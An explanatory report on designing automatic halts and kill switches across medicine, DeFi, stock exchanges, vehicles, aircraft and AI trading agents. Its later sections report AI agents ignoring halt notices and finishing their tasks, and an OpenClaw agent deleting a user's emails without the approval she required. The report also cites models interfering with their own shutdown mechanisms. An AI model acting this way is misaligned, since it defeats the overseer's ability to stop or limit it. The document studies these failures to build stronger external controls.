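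The harm was unusual for an alert, but not unique. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that tracked patient outcomes reported improvement. It named the Philadelphia trial as an exception. In another of the studies, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. If the recommended action is wrong for the patient, a block does more harm than a warning because it gets more compliance.

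### Pools that could be frozen and pools that could not

Balancer is a decentralized exchange. Its users deposit cryptocurrency in shared pools, and programs on a blockchain trade from those pools under fixed rules. On November 3, 2025, attackers began draining some of the pools on several networks. The Block's *Balancer plans to distribute $8 million in recovered funds* puts the loss at about $128.6 million, while AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* gives $121.1 million, citing Balancer's later post-mortem.

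Two versions of the same kind of pool were exposed. According to Balancer's preliminary report, as relayed by ForkLog, an outside monitoring service called Hypernative automatically suspended the newer version 6 pools and spared them extensive losses. The main damage fell on the version 5 pools, which Balancer could pause only for a limited time after each one launched, and that time had passed.

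The automatic halt was not especially fast. Rekt's *Balancer*, a reconstruction by a news site that covers cryptocurrency thefts, reports that the emergency controls took effect within 20 minutes of the first alert and that every version 6 pool Balancer could pause was frozen one minute later. Citigroup's whole incident lasted less than 20 minutes. But Balancer's freeze did not depend on engineers finding the cause, which they were still searching for, and Knight had no such halt.

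There is a case for letting the power to pause a pool expire, even though it looks like a mistake after a theft. Anyone who can freeze a pool can also do so for bad reasons or under pressure, and many people use decentralized finance precisely so that no company has that power over their money. The drawback is that a program can go on handling millions of dollars after the last way to stop it has expired.

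The older pools could not be paused, so people who wanted to protect the money in them had to take it out before the thieves did. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, a proposal on Balancer's governance forum, list about $3.9 million that friendly hackers recovered. Balancer, working with the security firm Certora, rescued another $4.1 million by emptying a different set of pools that were at risk but that no outsider had yet attacked. Judging by the block numbers in the proposal, this rescue took place on Ethereum about nine days after the first theft there. StakeWise, another cryptocurrency project, separately rescued about $19.7 million.

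The incident is a weak comparison between automatic and manual responses, because the two generations of pools differed in more than whether anyone could pause them, and nobody assigned the money to them at random. According to AMBCrypto's summary, the response protected or recovered $45.7 million, or 38 percent of the total, but this figure combines rescues with other emergency measures and can't show how much the automatic freeze saved. The incident does illustrate the effect of a missing final element, since the same alarm was far more useful where something at the end of the chain could still carry out the halt. Harrison (2026), in *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack*, reported that in September 2026, after attempts to restore profitability had failed, the chief executive of Balancer Labs proposed winding the exchange down.

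### What carries over to trading

Automatic action worked best where the hazard was clear, the safe state was known and a mistaken halt had only minor consequences. The prescribing trial met the first condition only in part and did not meet the other two.

| Automatic action | How clear is the hazard? | What is the safe state? | What does a false halt cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking behind another car | Clear from distance and speed | A slower or stationary car | A jolt and some risk from the car behind |
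| Suspending insulin | Fairly clear, within the sensor's error | No new insulin for up to two hours | A few hours of higher glucose |
| Blocking warfarin with the antibiotic | The drug combination is clear, but the patient's need is not | None that suits every patient | Up to three days without a needed drug |
| Freezing a pool | Clear once money starts to leave | The money stays in the pool | Users can't trade until someone lifts the freeze |

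Trading contains actions of both kinds. A limit on the size of an order resembles the car's brakes. Citigroup's $444 billion basket was more than 7,000 times what the trader meant to sell, so a program could have detected the danger from the total alone. The safe state was to keep the basket off the market. If the block had been a mistake, the trader would have lost a few minutes. For limits like this, the evidence from cars and pumps is a good reason to prefer an automatic block to a warning.

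Selling a whole position when an account reaches its loss limit is closer to the prescribing block. The loss is easy to measure, but it may come from a faulty program or from an ordinary bad day in the market. If the halt was a mistake, the firm can't undo the sale at the same price. Even a block on all new orders can stop trades the firm needs. Knight, for example, still had to buy back the shares it had sold short. A halt that refused every order would have stopped the faulty orders, but it would also have blocked those purchases unless someone could lift it selectively.

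The percentages can't be applied directly to trading. Rear-end crashes and low glucose happen often and in much the same way each time, so researchers can count thousands of them, but serious trading faults are rare and differ from one another. The time available to respond also varies far more in trading. A driver has perhaps a second or two after a warning, while Citigroup's trader had minutes. Automatic action should therefore help most where losses build as quickly as Knight's did, and less where a person has time to look at the screen and think.

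The prescribing trial also suggests a middle course for suspicious orders that might be legitimate, which is to require a second person to release them. Citigroup's trader could release a soft block with one click, whereas the clinicians in Philadelphia had to telephone the pharmacy. They still reordered the drug within ten minutes in 43 percent of cases, so the call was an obstacle they could often overcome. A trading firm could apply the same rule to unusually large orders. It would need someone on duty who can release them within minutes, because four patients in Philadelphia went without a drug they needed even though clinicians could always call the pharmacy.

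## Deciding when to halt

Fairly frequent false warnings are acceptable because someone checks each one before anything happens. A binding halt takes effect without that check, so its designer has to decide beforehand what to measure and how much evidence is enough to trigger it. Both choices are harder when the measurements come from the system that may be broken.

### What can start a halt

A trading halt usually starts from one of these triggers.

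| Trigger | Data it needs | How it fails if the data comes from the system being stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or drawdown | Executed trades, current prices and, for drawdown, the account's past peak | A program that has missed some of its own trades calculates too small a loss |
| Order rate | A count of orders, and a clock | Faulty code may bypass the counter, or a restart may set it back to zero |
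| Position size | Executed trades and resting orders | A program that wrongly records an order as failed sends it again and counts it once |
| Price movement | Recent market prices | If the program's price feed freezes, the market appears calm |
| Stale data | The time the exchange issued the latest price, and an independent clock | The program stamps an old price with the current time |
| Lost heartbeat | A message at fixed intervals | One part of the program keeps sending messages after another part has frozen |
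| Human command | A person with an accurate view of the account, and a working line to the final element | The screen shows the program's wrong figures, or the frozen program never processes the command |

An order counter can't trigger a halt if the code bypasses it, as Power Peg did after Knight changed its router's code. A drawdown limit has a less obvious weakness, because it depends on a stored record of the account's peak value. If an account has fallen from $500,000 to $460,000 and the program restarts, it may record $460,000 as the new peak. A 10 percent limit would then halt trading at $414,000 instead of $450,000.

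The usual remedy is to take the trades from the broker's or exchange's records and the prices from a feed that the trading program does not use. But a broker's records have gaps. Masso (2013), in *Don’t be killed by your brokers’ market access kill switches*, notes that many hedge funds use dozens of brokers, each of which sees only the orders that pass through it. Masso, the chief executive of a vendor in this market, advises funds to ask each broker how it counts unexecuted orders towards its limits and whether they share a connection with other clients, since a fault in another client's program could then halt their own trading.

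A firm needs several triggers because each one misses some faults. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, so a limit on order rate could have caught it long before anyone had calculated a loss. The same limit would have been little help at Citigroup, where the mistaken sale was huge but slow.

Builders of AI trading agents use some of the same triggers. Xia, You and colleagues (2026) list drawdown controls and stop-loss limits among the usual risk functions in *Agentic Trading*. Only 47 of the 80 systems they examined most closely had explicit transaction costs in their tests. A drawdown limit tuned without those costs would probably trip more often in live trading than its designer expected.

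### How much evidence is enough

The threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, given what the trigger has measured. C is the cost of a false halt, and L is the loss that halting would prevent if the fault is real. A system that halts pays C whenever there was no fault, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. A system that keeps running has an expected cost of p × L. Halting is cheaper when

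p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L).

If a false halt costs $20,000 and a justified one prevents a loss of $2 million, the firm should halt whenever the probability that something is wrong exceeds 20,000 / 2,020,000, or about 1 percent. It should therefore halt even if it is 98 percent sure that nothing is wrong.

When serious faults are rare, most halts from a "99 percent accurate" trigger can be false. Suppose a serious fault occurs on one trading day in 1,000, and the trigger catches 99 percent of faults but also goes off on 1 percent of ordinary days. Over 100,000 days, it would catch 99 of 100 faults and halt trading on 999 days without a fault, so only about 9 percent of its halts would be for real faults. That is still well above the threshold, so the firm should halt every time the trigger goes off. In a 250-day year, the firm would spend about $50,000 on false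 halts and prevent about $495,000 of losses on average.

Whether to halt depends on the protective action. If the halt sold the whole position, and a mistaken sale cost $500,000, the threshold would be 20 percent. The same alarm would then justify blocking new orders but not selling. L includes only the loss that a halt can still prevent, so it shrinks while the system waits.

The formula's weakest assumption is that C stays the same from one false halt to the next. After several false halts, people may raise the limit or disable the switch. Suppose each false halt carries a 5 percent chance that someone disables the switch for a year. That adds about $25,000 of lost protection to C, which more than doubles it and raises the threshold from 1 percent to about 2.2 percent. Designers therefore have reason to worry about nuisance halts even when each one seems to cost little.

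### Letting several measurements vote

A designer can reduce both missed faults and false halts by using several channels, which are separate sensors or calculations that can each signal a halt. Suppose each channel misses 1 percent of faults and trips falsely on 1 percent of ordinary days, and the channels' errors are independent. The results then depend on how many channels must agree before the system halts. The last column uses the fault rate and costs from the example above.

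| Channels that must agree | Missed faults | False halts on ordinary days | Average yearly cost of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single channel | 1% | 1% | $55,000 |
| One of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | $99,500 |
| Two of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | $10,400 |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | $1,600 |

If each channel independently has a 1 percent chance of missing a fault and a 1 percent chance of signaling a false one, a system that halts when either of two channels signals has a 0.01 percent chance of missing a fault (0.01²) and a 1.99 percent chance of a false halt (1 − 0.99²). Requiring both channels to agree swaps the two figures. If two of three channels must agree, each kind of error has a 0.0298 percent chance (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³), because at least two channels must be wrong together.

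One of two costs more here than a single channel, even though it looks like the safest choice. It halts when only one channel trips, but in that case the two channels' evidence cancels out and the probability of a fault returns to one in 1,000, well under the threshold. The ranking depends on the size of the potential loss. With a loss of $460 million, about what Knight lost, one of two would cost far less than two of two. Two of three costs less than both in either case.

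These calculations do not hold if the channels share a price feed. Three programs that calculate an account's loss from the same feed will all trip on the same wrong price, and they will all miss a fall in the market if the feed freezes. If a tenth of each program's false trips come from the feed, the false-halt rate for two of three rises from 0.03 percent to about 0.12 percent. If all of them come from the feed, the rate is 1 percent, the same as for a single program. Adding a fourth or fifth program on the same feed would not help, but using one price from a different source might.

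### Limit Up-Limit Down

US stock exchanges share a trigger of this kind. Under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down, they pause trading in a single stock when its price moves too quickly. The SEC approved the rule as a pilot in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. The LULD Operating Committee, which represents the exchanges and the brokers' regulator FINRA, describes how it works:

1. A shared data processor calculates a reference price, the average price of trades over the past five minutes. It changes this price only if the new average differs by at least 1 percent.
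2. The processor sets a lower and an upper band around the reference price, and exchanges must prevent trades outside them. For the larger companies' shares above $3, the bands are 5 percent away for most of the day, so a reference price of $25 gives bands at $23.75 and $26.25. For most other shares above $3 they are 10 percent away.
3. If the lowest price any seller will accept falls to the lower band, or the highest price any buyer will pay rises to the upper one, the stock enters a "limit state".
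4. Trading continues normally if all the orders at the band are executed or withdrawn within 15 seconds. If not, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five.

According to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*, trading then restarts with an auction, and a single order smaller than the standard trading unit can't cause a limit state.

The rule requires more evidence before the more disruptive action. Refusing one trade at an extreme price disrupts little, so it happens immediately. A pause stops everyone from trading the stock, so it can begin only after a 15-second wait to see whether the price was a passing error. The pauses are meant for more fundamental price moves, not erroneous trades or momentary gaps in liquidity (Federal Register, 2013).

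Because the reference price follows the market, the rule measures the speed of a fall rather than its total size. A stock could lose a fifth of its value over an hour without a pause if it fell steadily enough, so a trading firm still needs its own loss limit.

On June 3, 2024, the processor run by the Consolidated Tape Association, the shared source of the price bands, published wrong bands after a software release. FTF News quotes a notice listing 49 stocks whose pauses between 9:30 and 10:27 a.m. might have resulted from the error, while an exchange spokesperson quoted by the Lewiston Tribune (2024) put the number at up to 40. Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares appeared at $185.10, down 99.97 percent from $627,400, according to Sharecast's *NYSE technical glitch prompts trading halt on Berkshire Hathaway shares* (2024).

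The mechanism paused stocks that needed no pause and allowed trades near $185, which correct bands would have prevented. The New York Stock Exchange said it would cancel all the erroneous Berkshire trades at or below $603,718.30 (Fortune, 2024). Having more exchanges check the bands would not have helped, because they all received them from the same processor. Comparing Berkshire's class A and class B shares would have exposed the error at once, because the two normally move together and class B was down only 1.1 percent. The association fixed the problem by switching to a second data center that still ran the old software, although going back to the previous version had made matters worse at Knight.

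Evidence on how well the rule works in ordinary conditions is mixed. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, a white paper published by the SEC, compared the pilot with the simpler circuit breakers it replaced. They found no reduction in clearly erroneous trades, which the bands are meant to prevent. Pauses became rarer for the larger stocks but more frequent for the rest. The LULD Operating Committee believes the rule has reduced the harm from sudden price moves, and its *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to recalibrate the bands, but the committee is judging its own mechanism. The SEC (2026) has since approved bands for overnight trading, which the committee expects to start on December 6, 2026.

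### The test car that waited for its operator

Limit Up-Limit Down has time to wait 15 seconds before it halts trading. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, waited one second to guard against a false alarm, which was nearly all the time it had left before it crashed. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in its final report.

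A Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving system, with one employee aboard to take over in an emergency, hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's lane. It recognized that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was traveling at 43 miles per hour.

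Uber defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 0.71 g, about three-quarters of the maximum possible for the car on that road, or braking that built up too abruptly. In an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no signal that it had begun. After that second, the system would brake to its limit only if doing so would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

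In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car struck a woman at 39 miles per hour. She died at the scene. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked only after it.

Uber had reason to fear false alarms. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking. The agency accepted that a brief delay in braking may be reasonable in an experimental system. It criticized Uber for combining the delay with a design that did not brake when braking could only make a crash less severe, and for relying on an operator whose attention the company rarely checked.

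The one-second delay may also have mattered less than the limits on braking. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's timeline, braking at 0.71 g from the moment the system recognized the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 18 miles per hour. But the software also restricted how quickly braking could build up, and with that restriction the car would still have hit at about 35 miles per hour, so removing the delay alone would have helped only a little.

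Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic braking, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. After the crash, Uber phased out action suppression, allowed braking even when it could only soften a collision, and left Volvo's system switched on.

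### The aircraft that waits until its pilot is too late

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters is meant to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Its designers also feared that it would act when it didn't need to. It too waits, but in the last moments it takes control of the aircraft.

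Earlier F-16s had only warnings. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) explain in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* that a warning must sound early enough for a pilot to react. Many pilots flying low on purpose are in no danger at that point, so the warnings were often a nuisance and pilots learned to ignore them. An automatic system doesn't need to allow for human reaction time, so it can act after it is too late for the pilot to avoid the crash. By then, there are few harmless explanations for the flight path. In the formula, waiting raises p without reducing L, as long as the aircraft can still pull up in time.

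To determine when to take control, Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path of its escape maneuver, a roll to wings-level followed by a 5 g pull-up. It also scans a digital map of the terrain ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points. If the predicted path touches that profile, the system takes control, flies the maneuver and returns control to the pilot.

The designers of an Air Force collision avoidance system ranked their requirements: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. If preventing a collision might conflict with either of the first two, the system goes inactive. To find out what pilots would count as interference, the developers had them fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached their own comfort threshold and rate their anxiety. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes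 the resulting "nuisance budget", the window of time in which the system has to act. It runs from the point where an automatic pull-up stops being a nuisance to the last point where the aircraft would still clear the ground.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Trust mattered because pilots can switch the system off. They can also override it, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, which makes it a gated halt. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. Both counts come from the system's developers and leave out unnecessary pull-ups and any crashes the system failed to prevent.

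Auto GCAS also had an easier problem than Uber's car, because mountains don't move and the escape is nearly always upwards. Even so, Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) argue in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* that researchers still have not dealt adequately with nuisance activations.

A trading firm could also predict its escape by estimating what a rushed sale would cost. Take the earlier account, with 10,000 shares bought at $100 and a loss limit of $30,000. If selling them all in a hurry would bring in an average of 50 cents a share less than the current price, the sale would cost $5,000. The halt would then have to trigger by $97.50, because selling at $97 would push the loss past the limit. This estimate is less reliable than a prediction of a fighter's flight path because buyers may disappear just when the firm needs them, so it should include a safety margin.

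Aircraft and trading systems need different defaults when data is missing. According to the FAA VAIL Project, a ground-collision avoidance system that can't verify its orientation sensors inhibits itself, since a pull-up based on wrong data could fly the aircraft into the ground. A trading program that loses its price feed should usually trigger its halt and stop sending orders. But selling the whole position based on a frozen price would, like the pull-up, mean acting on data that may be wrong, so a stale-data trigger should only block new orders and leave the sale to a trigger that has a current price.

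## Placing the stop outside the system it stops

An enforcement point is a place that every action must pass through and where a halt can block it. A trading firm, for example, needs one between its trading program and the market to block new orders. In a process plant, the shutdown valve is an enforcement point because all the feed flows through one pipe, but software has no single path for its actions unless someone builds one.

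The hardest requirement is that every action must pass through the stop. Security engineers call this rule complete mediation, and Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, traces it to a classic list of design principles by Saltzer and Schroeder. A single unguarded route defeats it. For example, the broker Webull has an interface that lets AI agents trade, and its code includes limits on the value and quantity of an order. But Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, found that neither of the functions that check option orders uses those limits. Knight's $2 million limit was likewise not connected to the orders it should have stopped.

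The system under control must also be unable to alter the enforcement point. A loss limit inside a trading program stops working when the program freezes. AI agents add a further danger because some run code that the model has just written. Wang and Saxena report in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) that ContestTrade, a research system for picking stocks, runs Python code from the model's reply inside its own process. If that process also held a loss limit, the model's next piece of code could overwrite the limit.

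Finally, an enforcement point should fail closed, meaning it blocks any action it can't confirm is allowed. In Tallam's design, an action goes ahead only if every relevant check approves it, so a crashed check has the same effect as a refusal. The drawback is lost trading time. If an order needs approval from five services that each work 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, at least one will be down for an average of about two minutes in a 6.5-hour trading day.

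Munirathinam built a checker for Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, and set it to let operations through if the checker itself failed, so that it could never stop the servers from working. That is reasonable for a notice used to request that agents leave, but it would be a poor choice for a kill switch, because the fault that makes a halt necessary might also disable the checker.

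An enforcement point also needs a record of earlier requests. Tallam criticizes ordinary permission software for judging each request separately, because two actions that are harmless alone can be dangerous together, such as reading a confidential file and then sending a message outside the company. In trading, a cap of $1 million per order would let through a thousand orders of $900,000 each unless the enforcement point also kept a running total.

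### Four places to stop an order

An automated order typically starts in the strategy code, the program that decides what to trade. It then goes through the firm's gateway, which sends out orders from all the firm's programs, and through a broker to an exchange. A firm can put a halt at any of these places, but the information available differs from one place to another.

| Place | What it can observe | What it can stop | What it can miss |
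|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy code | The reason for each order, and its own record of trades | Its own orders | Its own faults, and what other programs are doing |
| Firm's gateway | Orders from every program that uses it | Any of those orders | Orders sent by another route |
| Broker | The client's orders and positions at that broker | Those orders, or the client's access | Positions at other brokers, and the purpose of an order |
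| Exchange | All orders and trades on that exchange | A member's orders, or all trading in a stock | Positions and losses built up elsewhere |

Suppose a firm wants to own at most $8 million of a stock and runs three programs, each with its own limit of $5 million. If all three react to the same wrong price, they can buy $15 million in total without any of them breaking its limit. A gateway with a firm-wide limit would stop them at $8 million. If two of the programs use one broker and the third uses another, the firm could still end up with $13 million, even if both brokers enforce the $8 million limit. The exchange has no reason to reject these orders, because it doesn't know how much the firm wants to own.

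A halt in the strategy code can use the most information about what the firm meant to do, but it is also the easiest for a fault to disable. A broker or exchange runs its controls on its own computers, where the faulty program can't reach them, but it can set only fairly loose limits because it can't tell a mistake from an unusual plan. Exchange-wide pauses are looser still and respond only to price. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, they did not start when hundreds of AI agents sold in response to a fake headline.

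The gateway is usually the best place for the main halt because it has the firm-wide total and is partly separate from the strategy. But the gateway can itself fail, as Knight's router did. A separate limit between the router and the exchanges would have kept working. For the same reason, a firm should ask its broker to enforce a second, higher limit. Traders should not be able to raise either limit themselves; Citigroup's traders did so hundreds of times.

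### Credentials that expire unless someone renews them

A halt normally depends on a command reaching the enforcement point, and that command can get lost. An expiring credential removes this dependence by working like a dead man's switch. The credential is a key or token that a program presents to prove it may act. It lasts only a short time, so a separate supervisor must keep renewing it. If the supervisor stops renewing it, whether deliberately or because it has crashed or lost its connection, the credential expires and the program loses access.

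In Tallam's design, every permission an agent holds has a time limit, and an agent that delegates work to another can pass on only permissions it holds. A test version of the decision-making core took less than ten microseconds per decision, so checking permissions before each action need not slow trading noticeably. Tallam, who works for the software company Kamiwaza, argues for the design's safety properties but does not formally prove them, and has not yet tested the full system with live agents.

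How long the credential should last depends on how much harm a late halt would do and how much a false one would. Suppose it lasts 25 seconds and the supervisor renews it every 10. When the supervisor stops renewing it, the program can keep trading for another 15 to 25 seconds. At Knight's average pace, it would have added $37 million to $62 million of unwanted positions in that time, less than 1 percent of what Knight built up.

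A shorter credential would stop the program sooner, but a brief network problem could then halt trading. If one renewal in 1,000 fails at random, the 25-second credential expires by mistake only when two renewals in a row fail, or about once in 430 trading days. A 15-second credential would expire after a single failure, more than twice a day. Network failures tend to come in clusters, so the longer credential would probably expire by mistake more often than this estimate. The firm therefore needs a direct command for fast halts, with expiry as the backup.

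A faulty program can request a new credential as regularly as a healthy one, just as it can keep sending a heartbeat, so the supervisor must use data from outside the program to decide whether to issue one. According to Wang and Saxena, the broker tastytrade gives an AI agent a token after a trial run of an order, and the agent must use it within 60 seconds to place the real order. Because the same agent requests and uses the token, it shows only that the real order matches the trial, and its expiry doesn't give anyone else a chance to stop the order.

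If the gateway checks credentials only at login, a program that is already connected can keep trading after its credential expires. A program that loses access also can't cancel its own resting orders, so the supervisor needs a separate credential that can cancel orders but not place them.

### Asking an agent to stop

Sending an AI agent a message is simpler than managing its credentials, and Munirathinam measured how often a message works. Munirathinam defines the Recuse Signal, a standard notice that a server can show to an agent. A "deny" notice is a request not to start. A "halt" notice is a request for an agent already at work to issue no more commands, report what it has done and return control to its operator. The standard explicitly rules out an unfinished task as a reason to continue.

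In the main halt experiment, Munirathinam had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, check a server's health by reporting its disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, which usually took about four commands. The halt notice came after the first or second command. In half of the trials it appeared at the end of the command's output, and in the other half as a message in the conversation. A later experiment repeated the version with the notice in the output, using GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

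| Model | Where the halt notice appeared | Acknowledged it | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In the first experiment, the OpenAI models ignored the halt in all 40 trials and ran about two and a half more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the job. When the notice was in the conversation, they mentioned it every time, but usually after finishing the work. An agent's acknowledgment of a halt is therefore not evidence that it has stopped.

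Gemini stopped in 80 percent of its 20 trials with a notice, so the OpenAI result doesn't apply to every model. With so few trials, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. Gemini probably didn't stop just because it had finished, since it completed the whole check in all ten trials without a notice.

Asking an agent not to start worked better overall than asking it to stop. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 of their trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini in 11. The open-weights model Llama 3.3 70B registered the notice in only three trials and did not withdraw in any of them. GPT-4o-mini never complied with a request to stop, while Gemini complied with those requests more often than with requests not to start. An operator who has tested one kind of request therefore can't assume the model will respond the same way to the other.

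The operator's instructions also mattered. In a smaller test, GPT-4o withdrew in all five trials when given only the task. When its instructions said that the server's owner had authorized the check, it withdrew in one of five, and continuing in the others may well have been correct. Among milder notices, a request to slow down had no measurable effect, and in 100 trials with a notice that only gave a warning, no agent passed the warning on to its operator.

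Munirathinam then moved the halt from the model to the harness. An interceptor read every tool result, and if it found the halt notice, it ended the run before the model could take another step. On a mock task with six models from four vendors, this stopped all 120 runs. When the models received the same notice as a request, they stopped in only 28 of 120 runs. Gemini accounted for 20 of those, so the other five models stopped in 8 of 100. The agents took 195 further actions after the requests and none after the interceptor acted. The interceptor did not halt any of the 60 runs without a notice.

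Munirathinam points out that the perfect score follows from the design, because the program can't continue once the interceptor has found the notice. The trials confirmed that the code worked with six models' ways of calling tools. They don't show how often it would work against an agent that can act outside the harness, or with a tool whose results never pass through the interceptor. The study also assumed cooperative agents and used a mock tool for this test. The live halt tests used one server, a short task and at most 20 trials per condition. Some agents counted as failing to stop may have been winding down, since they finished two harmless commands and then reported the halt.

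The interceptor is also weak as a kill switch because it acts on text in a tool's output, so anyone who can write to that output could halt the agent by copying the notice. A kill switch should use a separate command that only authorized people or programs can send. It should also be out of the model's reach, because in experiments that Munirathinam cites, some models interfered with the mechanism meant to shut them down.

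### The inbox that kept emptying

The same problem occurred outside a laboratory in February 2026. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had given OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent running on a computer in her home, access to her e-mail account. She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved, but it began deleting messages without her approval.

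Yue, a Meta AI safety researcher, wrote of the OpenClaw agent that deleted her emails, "I couldn't stop it from my phone" (quoted by Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). She ran to the computer. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent stopped only when she ended all its processes there. The agent reported that it had deleted or archived hundreds of messages.

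Yue said this happened because her instruction to wait had disappeared. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software condenses older parts of a long conversation, a step called compaction. The workflow had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the condensed version left out the instruction. The approval requirement had been only a sentence in the conversation, so nothing enforced it once the sentence was gone.

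Her later orders may have failed for a more mundane reason. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she twice told the agent to stop, in different words. Readers said that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". If they were right, that word alone would have ended the run, while a longer sentence in the same chat window went to the model as another request, which it might not follow.

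Release notes for a test version of OpenClaw support this reading. The version is numbered February 24, the day after the date PC Gamer shows on Yue's post. The developers added stop phrases such as "please stop", "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", included versions in other languages, and allowed punctuation after them. But the phrase still has to be the entire message. Someone watching an agent delete their mail can't be expected to remember that rule, and a stop button wouldn't require them to.

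Afterwards, the agent said it had added a rule to its memory file that it must get approval before acting. An instruction stored there is more likely to survive compaction, but it is still text that the model can ignore or rewrite. Since Yue had asked only for suggestions, a credential that let the agent read her mail but not delete it could have protected her better.

### How many trading agents have limits outside the model

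Wang and Saxena's two audits suggest that many builders of trading agents rely on the model in a similar way. Their *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examines 15 published academic designs, seven of which had released code. None of the seven enforces a stop-loss, a position limit or a drawdown limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a value that the model fills in when it writes its report. FinAgent has a stop-loss in a strategy that the program never runs. QuantAgent's paper describes a stop-loss and a separate risk agent, but its code contains neither.

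These releases are research prototypes, and none has code that sends orders to a broker, so the missing limits can't cost anyone money yet. The limits' absence becomes dangerous when someone connects the code to a real account and assumes it includes the protections described in the paper. Relying on the model to halt would also be slow. TradingAgents took more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration. At Knight's average pace, a firm would build up almost $600 million of unwanted positions in that time.

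An AI model did much of the code review, though its three runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings and the researchers checked the disagreements against the code. A separate automated search confirmed that no release contained an order path.

*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* covers systems much closer to handling real money. It audits AI agents that trade options (contracts that give the buyer the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price). Wang and Saxena scored 26 systems, including eight interfaces that brokers offer to AI agents. Seventeen of the 26 can place trades without a mandatory human step.

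| Who must approve a trade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Nobody, because the system has no approval gate | 10 |
| A gate exists, but the agent can clear it, it is off by default, or a setting removes it | 7 |
| A person must approve every order | 3 |
| The model can only veto trades | 2 |
| The system can't place orders | 4 |

The seven weak gates fail in different ways. The agent itself can satisfy tastytrade's token check. Robinhood skips its approval step if the customer asks it to, and schwab-mcp, an open-source tool, drops human approval if the user starts it with a particular option. A customer may have good reasons to remove a gate, but a firm that counts the gate as a safeguard needs to check whether it is on.

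Limits outside the model are somewhat more common than mandatory approval. Of the 22 systems that can place orders, 10 enforce such a limit before a trade, but only 3 of the 8 broker interfaces and 1 of the 7 more popular open-source projects do. The two systems with the most safeguards had zero and three stars on GitHub, a rough measure of developer interest.

An enforced limit can still apply to the wrong quantity. Suppose an agent sells someone the right to sell it 100 shares at $100 each, so it could have to buy them at that price after they have become worthless. To protect itself, it buys the right to sell 100 shares at $95 each. If it collects a net $1 a share from the two trades, the most it can lose is $400. If a misleading news item leads the agent to skip the second trade as a waste of money, it could lose $9,900, assuming it still collects $1 a share. A limit on the number of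 contracts would allow the agent to trade with or without the protection. Only 4 of the 22 systems calculate the largest possible loss and enforce a limit on it before the trade.

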